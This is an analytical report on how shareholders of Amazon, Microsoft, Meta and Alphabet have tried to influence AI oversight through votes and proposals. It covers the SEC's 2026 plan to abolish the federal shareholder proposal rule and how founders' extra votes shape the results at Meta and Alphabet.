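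All eleven Amazon directors won majorities at the company's meeting on May 20, 2026, although a coalition including SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and a Baptist mission society had campaigned against four of them. The coalition objected that Amazon had refused to put new shareholder proposals on that year's ballot (PRI, *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)*, 2026). It blamed the committee that nominates directors and oversees governance, and asked shareholders to vote against the committee's three members, Jonathan Rubinstein, Jamie Gorelick and Andrew Ng, and a former member, Patricia Stonesifer.

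A campaign like this costs far less than a proxy contest. The organizers have no candidates of their own and don't ask shareholders for authority to vote their shares, so federal rules exempt them from most of the paperwork.

Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that 10.0% of votes were against Rubinstein, 7.2% against Gorelick, 6.6% against Stonesifer and 5.6% against Ng, the four highest figures on the board. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chair, was next with 5.0%, even though he had become co-chief executive of another AI company, Project Prometheus, six months earlier.

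A year earlier, in May 2025, 4.5% of votes had gone against Gorelick and 5.0% against Bezos (Amazon, 2025). Opposition to Gorelick therefore rose by almost three percentage points, while opposition to Bezos did not change. The campaign may have caused that increase, but defeating even Rubinstein, the least popular director, would have taken five times as much opposition.

Amazon's shareholders can object in larger numbers to executive pay. In 2025, 22% of votes went against it. The company gave its top executives no stock awards that year, and opposition fell to 6% in 2026. The timing of the awards may explain the change just as well as the vote does.

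### Votes on AI proposals

Shareholders can raise AI risks more directly through proposals. This table gives the latest results for proposals about AI or the data centers and cloud services behind it.

| Company and meeting | What the proposal asked for | Votes for |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on data operations in countries with serious human rights problems | 27.5% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on whether its human rights checks prevent customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | 26.3% |
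| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on oversight of the data used in AI | 13.4% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on the risk of censorship in generative AI | 0.7% |
| Amazon, May 2026 | More reporting on how data centers affect climate commitments | 18.4% |
| Amazon, May 2026 | An advisory council on AI, oriented to workers | Under 0.001% |

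Support for the proposal on AI data at Microsoft fell by almost two thirds, from over 36% a year earlier. Shareholders might have been satisfied with what Microsoft had since disclosed, or large funds might have become less willing to back any proposal of this kind, but the vote totals alone don't show which.

Readers can learn almost nothing about investors' views from the last figure in the table. A worker presented the proposal for a council on AI and automation from the floor of the meeting, and it was not in Amazon's proxy statement. Most shareholders had already voted by proxy, so they had no chance to mark a choice on it. In such cases the company's representatives generally cast the absent shareholders' votes as they see fit. The proposal received 49,093 votes for and about 7.89 billion against, and the total, including abstentions, exactly equals the number of shares counted in each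 director's election. Amazon's managers almost certainly cast nearly all of those votes.

In 2025 Amazon's printed ballot had included a proposal on its AI practices. It failed along with seven other outside proposals, as GeekWire reported.

Microsoft's ballot for December 8, 2026 has four shareholder proposals, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026). They concern climate disclosure, human rights checks, data operations in conflict regions, and separating the jobs of chair and chief executive. The board opposes all four. The last could matter most for oversight, because Nadella is both chief executive and chair of the board that is supposed to supervise him. At Amazon, where Bezos is chair but not chief executive, a proposal to require an independent chair won 14.2% of the vote in May.

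The filers of the human rights proposal have combined holdings of over $300 million, up from $80 million the previous year, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). That is still about 0.01% of a company worth $3 trillion, so the proposal can pass only if institutions with far larger holdings support it.

These proposals mostly asked for reports, and mostly about harms already happening. None asked either board to set limits on dangerous capabilities or to give a committee the power to stop a release. The results are therefore only a rough guide to how shareholders would vote on proposals about catastrophic risk.

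### Who casts the votes

Index funds buy shares in every company in a market index. The three largest index fund managers, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, together hold roughly a fifth of a typical large American company. Pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and actively managed funds hold much of the rest. Individuals own a lot of stock but often don't vote it, and in director elections brokers can't vote clients' shares without instructions. These uninstructed shares made up 18% of the shares represented at Microsoft's 2025 meeting and 12% at Amazon's in 2026.

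Because institutions vote at thousands of meetings a year, many buy research and voting recommendations from proxy advisers. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate the business. For years, a campaigner who persuaded both advisers and the three big index managers had a good chance of winning. Engine No. 1 needed the largest index managers' votes to win its seats on ExxonMobil's board.

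That coalition has become harder to assemble. EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026) reports that lawsuits, regulation and political scrutiny are weakening the proxy advisers, and that large index managers' votes no longer move together. Glass Lewis plans to stop issuing a single house recommendation in 2027 and to help clients apply their own policies instead. BlackRock and Vanguard have each split their voting between separate teams, and the big managers let some clients choose how their portion of the shares is voted.

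Investors with more than 5% of a company can file a short disclosure form if they are not trying to influence control. In February 2025, the SEC's staff changed its guidance to say that an investor may lose this option if it makes its support for directors conditional on the company adopting a particular policy. An index manager can still vote against a director. But it can no longer safely warn the board beforehand that it will do so unless the company creates, for example, a model safety committee, and without that warning the company has little reason to negotiate.

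Norway's sovereign wealth fund shows how a large investor with stated ethical expectations votes. In mid-2025 it owned 1.35% of Microsoft, a stake worth $50 billion, and was the eighth-largest shareholder. Fouche and Adomaitis reported that before the December meeting the fund said it would support the proposal for a report on countries with human rights problems and oppose Nadella's reappointment as chair. Yet it voted against the proposal on customers' misuse of AI and cloud services, Skjeseth wrote in *Norway* (2025). At Amazon in 2026 it voted for all eleven directors, including the four the coalition opposed, according to NBIM, the fund's manager.

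The Norwegian broadcaster NRK reviewed the fund's votes at about 850 technology companies since 2013 and found that it had backed 89.8% of management proposals and opposed 54.6% of shareholder proposals, according to MojaNorwegia's *Norweski gigant pod ostrzałem. Najsłynniejszy fundusz świata blokował rozwój?* (2026). The fund had also voted against several requests for information on AI ethics and risk. Carine Smith Ihenacho, who is responsible for the fund's voting, replied that boards know their companies best and that shareholder proposals are often too detailed or serve particular groups. The fund prefers to influence companies through private dialogue. Digi.no's commentary on the review, *Å ikke velge er også et valg*, argues that dialogue is much less effective without votes, because a vote shows a company how serious an owner is.

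### Would a diversified investor vote for caution?

Investors who own the whole market arguably have a financial reason to want AI developers to be careful. An investor who holds only Microsoft gets the full benefit of a risky release and bears only Microsoft's share of the losses from any disaster. An index fund also holds the airlines, banks and retailers that a disaster would damage.

Suppose Microsoft makes up a fraction *w* of a portfolio. Releasing a model early would raise Microsoft's value by *g*, but there is a probability *p* of an accident that cuts the value of every company by *L*. Ignoring any other effects, the release helps the investor only if

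*wg* > *pL*.

If *g* is 4%, *p* is 1% and *L* is 30%, the expected loss is 0.3%. For an investor who owns only Microsoft shares, *w* is 1, and the 4% gain exceeds that loss. An index fund with 5% of its money in Microsoft would gain only 0.2%, which is less than the expected loss, so it should prefer to wait. The fund would also lose less if a rival got ahead, because it probably owns shares in the rival.

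Laster's ruling in the Meta case limits only what directors owe, so shareholders may still vote with their other investments in mind.

But the benefits of AI also spread across a portfolio, which weakens the argument. If the same release made every other company half a percent more valuable, the index fund's expected gain would be almost 0.7%, and it would favor the release. The fund's choice then depends on how likely and how large the accident is, and people disagree about both. An investor who puts *p* at one in a thousand will see little reason to wait. Even an investor who takes the risk seriously may count only the financial loss.

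Fund managers also have weaker incentives to oversee companies than the investors whose money they hold. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) argue in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* that index fund managers have reason to spend too little on oversight and to defer too much to executives. A manager that charges 0.05% a year and saves its clients $1 billion earns an extra $500,000 in annual fees. Its competitors' clients, who hold the same stocks, benefit without paying anything. A manager in a public dispute with Microsoft might also lose business or attract political attention.

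The voting so far fits this second view better. Norway's fund invests across the world economy on behalf of future generations, so it is about as close as any real investor comes to the diversified owner in the theory. Yet it describes its job as earning returns and usually supports management.

### Effects on safety oversight

There is little sign that shareholders have changed how either board oversees dangerous models. No director has lost a seat over AI in these elections, and no AI proposal has come near a majority.

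Microsoft's investigation of its work for the Israeli military comes closest to a success. The company first found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people. A second review found that the military had stored mass surveillance data on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft published a summary in June 2026. Investors had pressed for such scrutiny, and the 26% vote may have encouraged the company to publish something. But Investor Advocates for Social Justice itself says that the second review came only after press reports and calls the summary inadequate. The case also concerned a customer's conduct rather than whether a model was safe to release.

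Small shareholders have had more success on procedural matters. In September 2026, Microsoft agreed with Paul Chesser, a conservative activist, to leave its requirements for submitting shareholder proposals unchanged for another year, whatever the SEC does, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026).

Both boards have people and committees that could examine AI risks. Microsoft says its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee reviews the company's policies on social responsibility, but reviewing a policy is a much weaker power than blocking a release. Amazon's board includes two computer scientists, Daniel Huttenlocher and Andrew Ng, and Amazon says their knowledge helps it assess AI. The board nominated both, and no outside campaign put them there. Technical knowledge also doesn't guarantee caution, since Ng has long argued that fears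 of an AI catastrophe are exaggerated.

Private pressure might have achieved more than the votes suggest. Amazon reports that it spoke with 66 of its 100 largest outside shareholders between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and that independent directors joined talks with holders of more than 22% of its stock. Neither Amazon nor these shareholders have published what they said about AI.

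## The 2026 plan to end the federal shareholder proposal rule

Nearly all of the AI proposals at Microsoft and Amazon reached the ballot through the SEC's Rule 14a-8, which requires a listed company to include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy materials at the company's expense. On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish the rule. Without the rule, an investor with a small stake could still raise AI safety at an annual meeting, but most shareholders might never get to vote on it.

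### Who can file and what a company can leave out

The SEC adopted the first version of the rule in 1942. A shareholder can now submit a proposal after holding $2,000 of the company's stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one, according to the SEC. Shareholders can't combine their holdings to reach these amounts, but they are far smaller than the 3% stake that most companies require for nominating directors through proxy access.

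The company must print a qualifying shareholder's proposal unless one of 13 exclusions applies, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026) explains. Proxy Preview's *Contesting Proposals at the SEC* lists several that could affect AI proposals:

- The proposal deals with ordinary business or tries to micromanage the company.
- The company has already done most of what the proposal asks.
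- Shareholders recently voted on much the same proposal and gave it too little support. The minimum is 5% after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after that. Microsoft could use this exclusion against a repeat of its 2025 proposal on AI censorship, which won 0.7%.

The ordinary business exclusion is the hardest to predict. Releasing models is everyday business for an AI developer, but the SEC has long made an exception for policy issues so significant that shareholders should vote on them. SEC staff said in *Shareholder Proposals Staff Legal Bulletin No. 14M (CF)* (February 2025) that they would judge significance case by case for each company. That probably helps a filer at a frontier AI developer, where model risks are central to the business. A request for a safety committee is also less likely to count as micromanagement than a proposal listing capabilities that no model may have.

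### Why boards respond to advisory votes

A board can lawfully ignore an advisory proposal even if it wins 90% of the vote. Open Casebook attributes the influence of such proposals to signaling and reputation. Directors also face the same shareholders at the next election, so they can use the result to gauge how many votes they might lose.

Filers can also bargain before the vote by offering to withdraw a proposal if the company makes a commitment. New York City's comptroller spread proxy access to hundreds of companies largely this way, which is the best evidence that advisory proposals can change how boards work.

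In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe linking the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in the share price. McRitchie frequently files shareholder proposals and brought the unsuccessful suit against Meta's directors over harm to diversified shareholders. The research concerns matters such as election rules, so it provides little evidence about whether a report on AI would benefit shareholders or make a model safer.

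Most AI proposals that have relied on the rule asked for reports. Shareholders have asked Microsoft to report on customers' misuse of AI, Amazon on how data centers affect its climate goals, and Meta and Alphabet on misinformation generated by AI.

### How the SEC's staff stopped judging exclusions

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, which said the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. The shareholder who filed the proposal could contest the request. The letters were not binding, but both sides usually treated the staff's view as final. The staff handled well over 100 requests a year.

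On November 17, 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop judging nearly all companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the season ending in September 2026. Under the replacement process described in the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026), a company could declare that it had a reasonable basis for leaving out a proposal, and the staff would reply that they did not object, relying only on that declaration. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) compares this to a rubber stamp. In August 2026 the staff stopped replying at all, although companies must still notify the SEC when they exclude a proposal.

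Companies still put most shareholder proposals to a vote. A&O Shearman reports that shareholders submitted 627 proposals in the 2026 season, 19% fewer than a year earlier, and that 63.5% of them went to a vote, up from 60%. Environmental and social proposals each fell by about a third, while governance proposals rose by about 21%. Shareholders may have moved toward proposals that companies can't easily exclude. If so, a request for a board committee on AI safety, which looks like a governance proposal, might have better prospects than a request for a report on AI's social harms.

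Glass Lewis' *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (2026) found that companies were much more likely to resist proposals from individual activists than those from institutions.

Shareholders filed six lawsuits over excluded proposals during the season. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC’s Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counts fewer than 30 such suits in the previous 50 years. In one of the six, New York City pension funds sued AT&T for leaving out a proposal on workforce diversity data, and the company soon agreed to include it. Three suits settled, two ended largely in the companies' favor and one ended in the filer's favor. The court decisions all depended on the ordinary business exclusion, with results that are hard to reconcile, according to Jones Day's *Recent Shareholder Proposal Litigation Underscores the Need for Shareholder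 Proposal Reform*.

According to ESG Dive, SEC chairman Paul Atkins pointed out in July 2026 that the lawsuits challenged only a small fraction of the exclusions, and he concluded that companies and filers did not need the SEC's staff as an intermediary. But the number of lawsuits is weak evidence that the other exclusions were justified, because few people with $2,000 of stock would pay for a case in federal court, whereas arguing before the SEC's staff cost them little.

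### What the SEC proposed in September 2026

The SEC wants to abolish Rule 14a-8 mainly because it says it never had the authority to adopt it. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the agency regulate the solicitation of proxies "in the public interest or for the protection of investors." The SEC now interprets this as a power to require disclosure and prohibit misleading statements, and says state law decides what shareholders may vote on. It also argues that the rule's age makes no difference. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8* quotes the agency as saying that agencies "may not add to their powers by adverse possession," the doctrine that lets someone gain title to land by occupying it for long enough.

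A related change, to Rule 14a-4(c), concerns proposals that a shareholder brings to the meeting but the company leaves off its proxy card. Companies can often vote absent shareholders' shares on such proposals. The proposing shareholder can currently prevent this by sending its own proxy materials to the holders of enough shares to pass the proposal.

Under the change, the company could vote those shares anyway. It would have to describe the proposal briefly in its proxy statement, say how it intends to vote, and put a box on the proxy card that shareholders can tick to withhold their votes. A single box could cover every omitted proposal, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). Shareholders who return the company's card without ticking the box would give management their votes on all the omitted proposals.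 The SEC considered reversing this default and requiring a separate box for each proposal, but proposed neither.

In a separate release, the SEC also proposed to end notices of exempt solicitation. Large shareholders must file these notices when they write to other shareholders urging them to vote a certain way but don't ask for their proxies. Smaller campaigners began filing them voluntarily because it was a cheap way to put their arguments in the SEC's public database, where investors look for company documents. In January 2026, SEC staff had already cited abuses and said they would object to voluntary notices. Campaigners could still publish their arguments elsewhere.

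### A vote on an AI safety committee, before and after

Suppose an investor has held $30,000 of stock in an AI developer for a year and wants the company's board to set up a committee to review dangerous models before release. Shareholders with a billion votes take part in the annual meeting, all by proxy, and holders of 300 million of those votes like the idea.

Under the current rules, the investor submits the proposal, and the company might try to exclude it as ordinary business. If the company includes it in the proxy statement, it gets 300 million votes for and 700 million against. It fails, but the board learns that shareholders casting 30% of the votes want a safety committee.

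Now suppose the SEC abolishes Rule 14a-8 but leaves Rule 14a-4(c) alone. The company leaves the proposal off its proxy card, so the investor sends its own card to the holders of a majority of the shares. Only some of the supporters, with 50 million votes, return it. The company can't vote the other 950 million on this proposal, so depending on how its bylaws count votes, the proposal might pass. That risk would probably push the company to print the proposal on its own card, and the SEC wants to remove this pressure.

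If the SEC makes both changes, the company can vote the remaining shares itself. Suppose holders of another 100 million tick the box.

| Rules | For | Against | Not voted | Support among votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules, proposal on the company's card | 300 million | 700 million | 0 | 30% |
| Rule 14a-8 abolished, Rule 14a-4(c) unchanged | 50 million | 0 | 950 million | 100% |
| Both changes | 50 million | 850 million | 100 million | 5.6% |

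The same number of shareholders want the committee in all three cases. Ticking the box helps the proposal less than voting for it, because it only keeps management from voting those shares. Something close to the last row happened at Amazon in May 2026, when a worker proposed an AI council from the floor.

A well-organized investor could do better than 5.6%, because institutions hold much of the stock and could vote on the investor's proxy card. Soliciting votes might not cost much either. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions, brought five proposals to a vote at the mining company Warrior Met Coal and spent $15,000 on the solicitation, according to Jones Day. Reaching the holders of a majority of the shares at a company as large as Microsoft would probably cost more.

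### The case for abolishing the rule, and the replies

Atkins (2026) argues in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* that shareholders' rights belong to state law, and that a federal rule has discouraged states from writing their own rules. In his view, whenever the SEC decides what counts as ordinary business, it answers a question that should be left to a state. A&O Shearman calls the claim that the SEC lacks this power startling, because the SEC would then presumably have lacked it for decades.

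The SEC's 2010 argument for proxy access also applies here, because a right to make proposals at a meeting is worth little when nearly all shareholders have voted before it starts. A court could accept that point and still conclude that Congress never gave the SEC this power.

The SEC also cites cost, estimating that abolishing the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie objects that the agency put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. Opponents of the plan could cite a 2011 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down the proxy access rule, partly because the SEC had weighed its costs and benefits unevenly. That precedent would not help them if a court agreed that the SEC had no authority for the rule, since the costs and benefits would then be irrelevant.

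Critics also complain that a few individuals and advocacy groups file many of the proposals and use them to promote causes that most shareholders reject. According to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Unveils Delaware Law Strategy to 'Depoliticize' Shareholder Meetings*, Atkins said 49% of proposals in the 2025 season concerned environmental and social issues, which he said typically receive less support than others. The SEC also says filers can exploit a company's fear of litigation to win concessions.

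Frequent filers can answer that they get nothing unless other shareholders vote with them or the board agrees to a deal, and that minimum support levels already block repeat proposals that won too few votes. The SEC thinks settling so many proposals without a vote departs from the rule's purpose, while filers count a settlement as a success. A board that creates a safety committee after talking to its investors has not obviously been bullied, though boards probably do agree to some deals just to get rid of a nuisance.

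Malinconico, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, makes the more practical argument that abolishing the rule would end the swings in how the SEC interprets it when administrations change. For example, in 2022, under a Democratic chair, the SEC proposed to make three of the exclusions harder to use, and in June 2025 it withdrew the plan, as EIN Presswire's *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2025) reports.

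A petition from supporters of the rule suggests milder remedies, such as having SEC staff judge only disputed exclusions or significant policy questions (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*). Atkins replies that any version of the rule would keep the SEC entangled in state law. A federal statute could settle the question of the SEC's authority, and McRitchie notes that even some people who support abolishing the rule want one.

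Ending the rule might also make disputes more hostile. Corso (2026) reports in *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits* that commenters warned of more lawsuits against companies. Shareholders might also vote against directors, as the coalition at Amazon did after the company refused to print new proposals.

### The plan's progress by December 2026

The public comment period closed on November 20, 2026, and the rule was still in force in early December. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner considers approval likely, perhaps with a few adjustments, because all of the SEC's current commissioners are Republicans (*SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements*, 2026). McRitchie warns that a final vote could come before the 2027 annual meeting season. A&O Shearman thinks the plan is unlikely to affect that season.

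A lawsuit could also suspend the change, according to experts cited in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026). McRitchie wants Congress to be ready to overturn the change, but President Trump would presumably veto a resolution to do so, since in 2025 he ordered the SEC's chairman to consider revising or rescinding the rule.

### What Delaware and Texas law would allow

Delaware's corporate statute doesn't mention advisory proposals. According to Fenwick, lawyers have long assumed that shareholders may make them, and the SEC's rule contains a note to the same effect. In October 2025 Atkins suggested that such proposals might not be a proper subject for shareholders under Delaware law. The SEC's staff were still willing to rule on that argument during the following proxy season, but no company asked them to.

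Without the federal rule, Delaware's legislature and courts would have to decide when companies must print shareholder proposals. Until they did, much would depend on each company's bylaws, which boards can often change without a shareholder vote. A board could promise to keep printing proposals on the old terms or refuse to print any. Boards would probably also tighten their bylaws, because many companies currently set no minimum stake for bringing a proposal to a meeting, so a holder of one share could bring dozens.

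Proposals to amend the bylaws have a firmer basis, because Delaware's statute gives shareholders the power to amend them. Under the *CA* ruling, the investor in the example would have a fair chance with a bylaw requiring a committee to report on dangerous models before release. But Delaware law doesn't require the company to print the proposal, so the investor would still have to pay to reach other shareholders.

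Texas has gone further in management's favor by letting companies incorporated there opt in, since September 2025, to much higher ownership thresholds for making proposals. The law doesn't specify whether a company must print a proposal that meets those thresholds, according to Mondaq's *The SEC’s Proposals For The Rescission Of Rule 14a-8 And Other Changes* (2026).

Atkins expects competition between states to produce better rules. Opponents fear a race to the bottom, because managers have a large say in where a company incorporates and may prefer the state that protects them most. Delaware earns a lot from incorporations, so it would have a reason to match Texas's rules if companies threatened to leave.

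## Meta and Alphabet: founders with extra votes

Shareholders can put AI proposals on the ballot at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and at Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind. But they can't pass a proposal that the founders oppose, because Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have about 53% at Alphabet.

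### Who holds the votes

Meta and Alphabet both have Class A stock with one vote per share and Class B stock with ten, and the founders own most of the Class B. Alphabet also has Class C stock, which has no votes. The figures below come from Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) and Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), except for the number of Class C shares, which comes from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026).

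| April 2026 | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares (one vote) | 2.20 billion | 5.82 billion |
| Class B shares (ten votes) | 342 million | 836 million |
| Class C shares (no vote) | None | 5.46 billion |
| Founders' part of the voting shares | 13.5% | 11.2% |
| Founders' part of the votes | 60.8% | 52.7% |

Alphabet does not report how much Class C stock its founders own, so 11.2% is not their full stake in the company. Alphabet also pays employees in Class C, so it can issue them any amount of stock without reducing the founders' voting power. Meta pays employees in Class A, so Zuckerberg's voting power shrinks slightly as the company issues new shares.

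Zuckerberg could also lose his majority by selling shares. Class B shares generally become Class A when their holder sells them, and if about a third of them converted, Class B would lose its majority of the votes. But Meta's charter would then automatically give the company a staggered board, with only some seats up for election each year, and only the directors could fill vacancies. Shareholders with a majority of the votes would still have to win two annual elections to take control of the board.

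At Alphabet, neither Page nor Brin has a majority of the votes alone. If they disagreed about a proposal, it could pass with one founder's support and roughly half of the other votes cast. There is no public sign that they have ever voted on opposite sides. At Meta, an outsider who wants to change the board has to persuade Zuckerberg.

### Meta's 2026 votes

All ten shareholder proposals failed at Meta's meeting on May 27, 2026, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The most popular, a proposal for a yearly vote on executive pay, got 27% of the vote. A proposal for one vote per share got 26%, one to disclose voting results by share class got 20%, and one for a report on oversight of AI data use got 10%.

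It is hard to tell from these totals what other shareholders want, because Zuckerberg casts most of the votes. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026), who filed the proposal on disclosure, urged shareholders to make Meta publish separate results for each class of shares. Meta's board replied that shareholders already have the information they need to assess the results. The board is partly right, since anyone willing to make a few assumptions can subtract Zuckerberg's votes from the totals.

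Let *F* be the votes for a proposal, *A* the votes against and *Z* the founder's votes. If the founder voted every share against, support among everyone else was

*F* / (*F* + *A* − *Z*).

The proposal for one vote per share got 1.313 billion votes for and 3.648 billion against. Zuckerberg had 3.419 billion votes, so other shareholders cast about 229 million votes against the proposal, and about 85% of their votes were in favor.

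This estimate ignores abstentions and assumes that Zuckerberg followed the recommendation of the board he chairs. Almost all the Class B stock was present at the meeting, so he almost certainly voted. Turnout was 92% of the voting power overall, but about 80% excluding Zuckerberg's shares. Some of that 80% did not count on this proposal because it belonged to clients who had given their brokers no instructions. Even if every outside share that did not vote had opposed the proposal, support would have been about 60%.

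Zuckerberg's votes also hid other shareholders' opposition to a director. John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor and chairs the carmakers Stellantis and Ferrari, attended fewer than three quarters of his board and committee meetings at Meta in 2025. He officially won with 83% of the vote, but if Zuckerberg supported him, other shareholders withheld about 55% of their votes.

### Alphabet's 2026 votes

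On June 5, 2026, Alphabet's ten shareholder proposals also failed. The one for equal voting rights got 31.1% of the vote, almost the same as the 30.7% reported in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023).

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that 96% of other shareholders supported equal voting. That figure assumes that every Class B share was voted against it, but Page and Brin own only 89% of the class. Subtracting just their votes gives 79%. The choice of which votes to exclude matters more for the vote on executive pay, because it changes whether a majority of outside shareholders approved. Approval was about 52% excluding only the founders' votes, but 41% excluding all of Class B.

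The proposal with the most prominent backer, Norway's sovereign wealth fund, concerned how governments use Google's cloud and AI services. It called for a report on whether gaps in Alphabet's oversight could let its products assist surveillance, censorship or the targeting of people, and cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. The fund supported the proposal against the board's advice, as Nolan (2026) reported in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*.

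More than 40 investors led by Zevin Asset Management had campaigned for the report. They managed $1.15 trillion between them but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet stock, or 0.05% of the company. Nolan noted that the investors did not expect to win and hoped the pressure would lead to a serious review. The proposal got 6.0% of the vote.

This table uses the same method for both companies, on the assumption that the founders voted against every proposal. The last column excludes abstentions.

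| Company | What the proposal asked for | Official support | Estimated support without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | One vote per share | 26% | 85% |
| Meta | Voting results by share class | 20% | 65% |
| Meta | Report on AI data use | 10% | 33% |
| Meta | Assessment of how AI chatbots affect data protection | 7% | 21% |
| Meta | Report on linking executive pay to child safety | 3% | 11% |
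| Alphabet | One vote per share | 31% | 79% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI data use | 12% | 31% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI misinformation | 9% | 24% |
| Alphabet | Report on data privacy and government use of cloud and AI | 6% | 15% |
| Alphabet | Formal oversight of AI by the audit committee | 4% | 10% |

The founders' votes defeated the proposals on voting rights, but the AI proposals would have failed even without those votes. Outside shareholders still supported the AI proposals more than shareholders did at Microsoft, where a proposal for a report on AI data got 13% of the vote in December 2025. They may trust Meta and Alphabet less with personal data, and it is also easier to cast a protest vote for a proposal that has no chance of passing.

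The last result matters most for safety oversight. A Canadian church pension fund and its allies asked Alphabet to make its audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI and its risks to human rights. Giving a board committee this responsibility is closer to what a safety campaigner would want than a report on misinformation. The proposal received only about a tenth of the votes outside the founders' control.

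### What the boards do about AI

Meta's audit and privacy committee oversees whether products comply with the law and company policy, including on generative AI and young people's well-being. The company created the committee in June 2025, and it met five times that year. A separate risk and strategy committee, which met twice, advises the board on balancing growth against risk. Its four members include the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down would cost lives. Meta does not say that either committee can block a model's release.

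Meta has chosen to have a majority of independent directors, although as a controlled company it doesn't have to. Eleven of its twelve directors count as independent under the stock exchange's rules. Those rules mostly concern jobs and payments, so a director can be independent and still owe the seat to Zuckerberg. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee that recommends board candidates, was chief financial officer of Zuckerberg's philanthropic organization from 2017 to 2019.

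Alphabet's full board is responsible for AI strategy and risk. In October 2025 it set up a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The committee can demand any company record and question any employee, but it met once in 2025 and, according to Alphabet, considers AI risks "as needed". Its three members also make up the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts and met 13 times that year.

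Shareholders who filed the AI oversight proposal complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties in the same reorganization. The board answered that broad wording lets committees respond as new risks arise, and that leaving AI to the full board makes every director accountable for it. This is a reasonable way to run a company whose whole business depends on AI, but it leaves no director specifically responsible for asking whether the next model is dangerous.

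No public record shows either board delaying, changing or stopping a model for safety reasons. Boards rarely publish such decisions, so some may have happened in private. Meta's best-known failure suggests that oversight missed a serious problem. In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document permitted the company's AI chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after the reporter asked about them.

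Meta also promised in a 2025 framework to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce. The framework left that judgment to senior leaders, and Zuckerberg heads the company.

### Changes forced by courts and regulators

Courts and regulators have changed these two boards more than shareholder votes have. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy and required it to have a board privacy committee of independent directors. Shareholders had no way to demand this oversight. Members of Meta's audit and privacy committee still have to meet the FTC's conditions.

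Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee also came out of a lawsuit, a derivative suit in which shareholders claimed that directors had let the company break antitrust law. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to settle by spending $500 million over ten years on compliance and creating the board committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* instead attributes the committee's creation to the proposal on AI oversight. That is unlikely, because the proposal criticizes changes that Alphabet made when it set up the committee.

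At Meta, a lawsuit stopped Zuckerberg from strengthening his control. In 2016 the board approved a plan to issue non-voting stock, which would have let him give away most of his wealth and keep his majority. Shareholders sued. Court filings showed that Andreessen, one of the directors negotiating with Zuckerberg on other shareholders' behalf, had texted him advice during the talks. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial.

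More recently, Meta's current and former directors and officers agreed to pay the company $190 million to settle a derivative suit over privacy. The shareholders who proposed equal voting in 2026 called it the second-largest settlement on record in a case about failed oversight.

These cases relied on privacy or antitrust law, or on the duty to treat other shareholders fairly when a founder seeks more control. A shareholder who thinks a model is too dangerous to release usually can't point to a violation of those laws or that duty.

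### The child-safety settlement

In August 2026 Meta reached a settlement over child safety. Shareholders had proposed action on the subject for years and lost every vote. The company was already under heavy legal pressure. In March, a New Mexico jury had ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of its platforms while sexual predators targeted children, according to ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that includes many religious groups. More than 2,000 other cases were pending.

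The shareholders' latest proposal asked Meta to study whether it could link executives' pay to child safety. The proposal's supporters held over $800 million of stock and argued that the lawsuits showed a growing financial risk. Meta's board replied that it already prioritized young people's safety and that its compensation committee was best placed to decide on pay. The company had also introduced accounts for teenagers with built-in protections.

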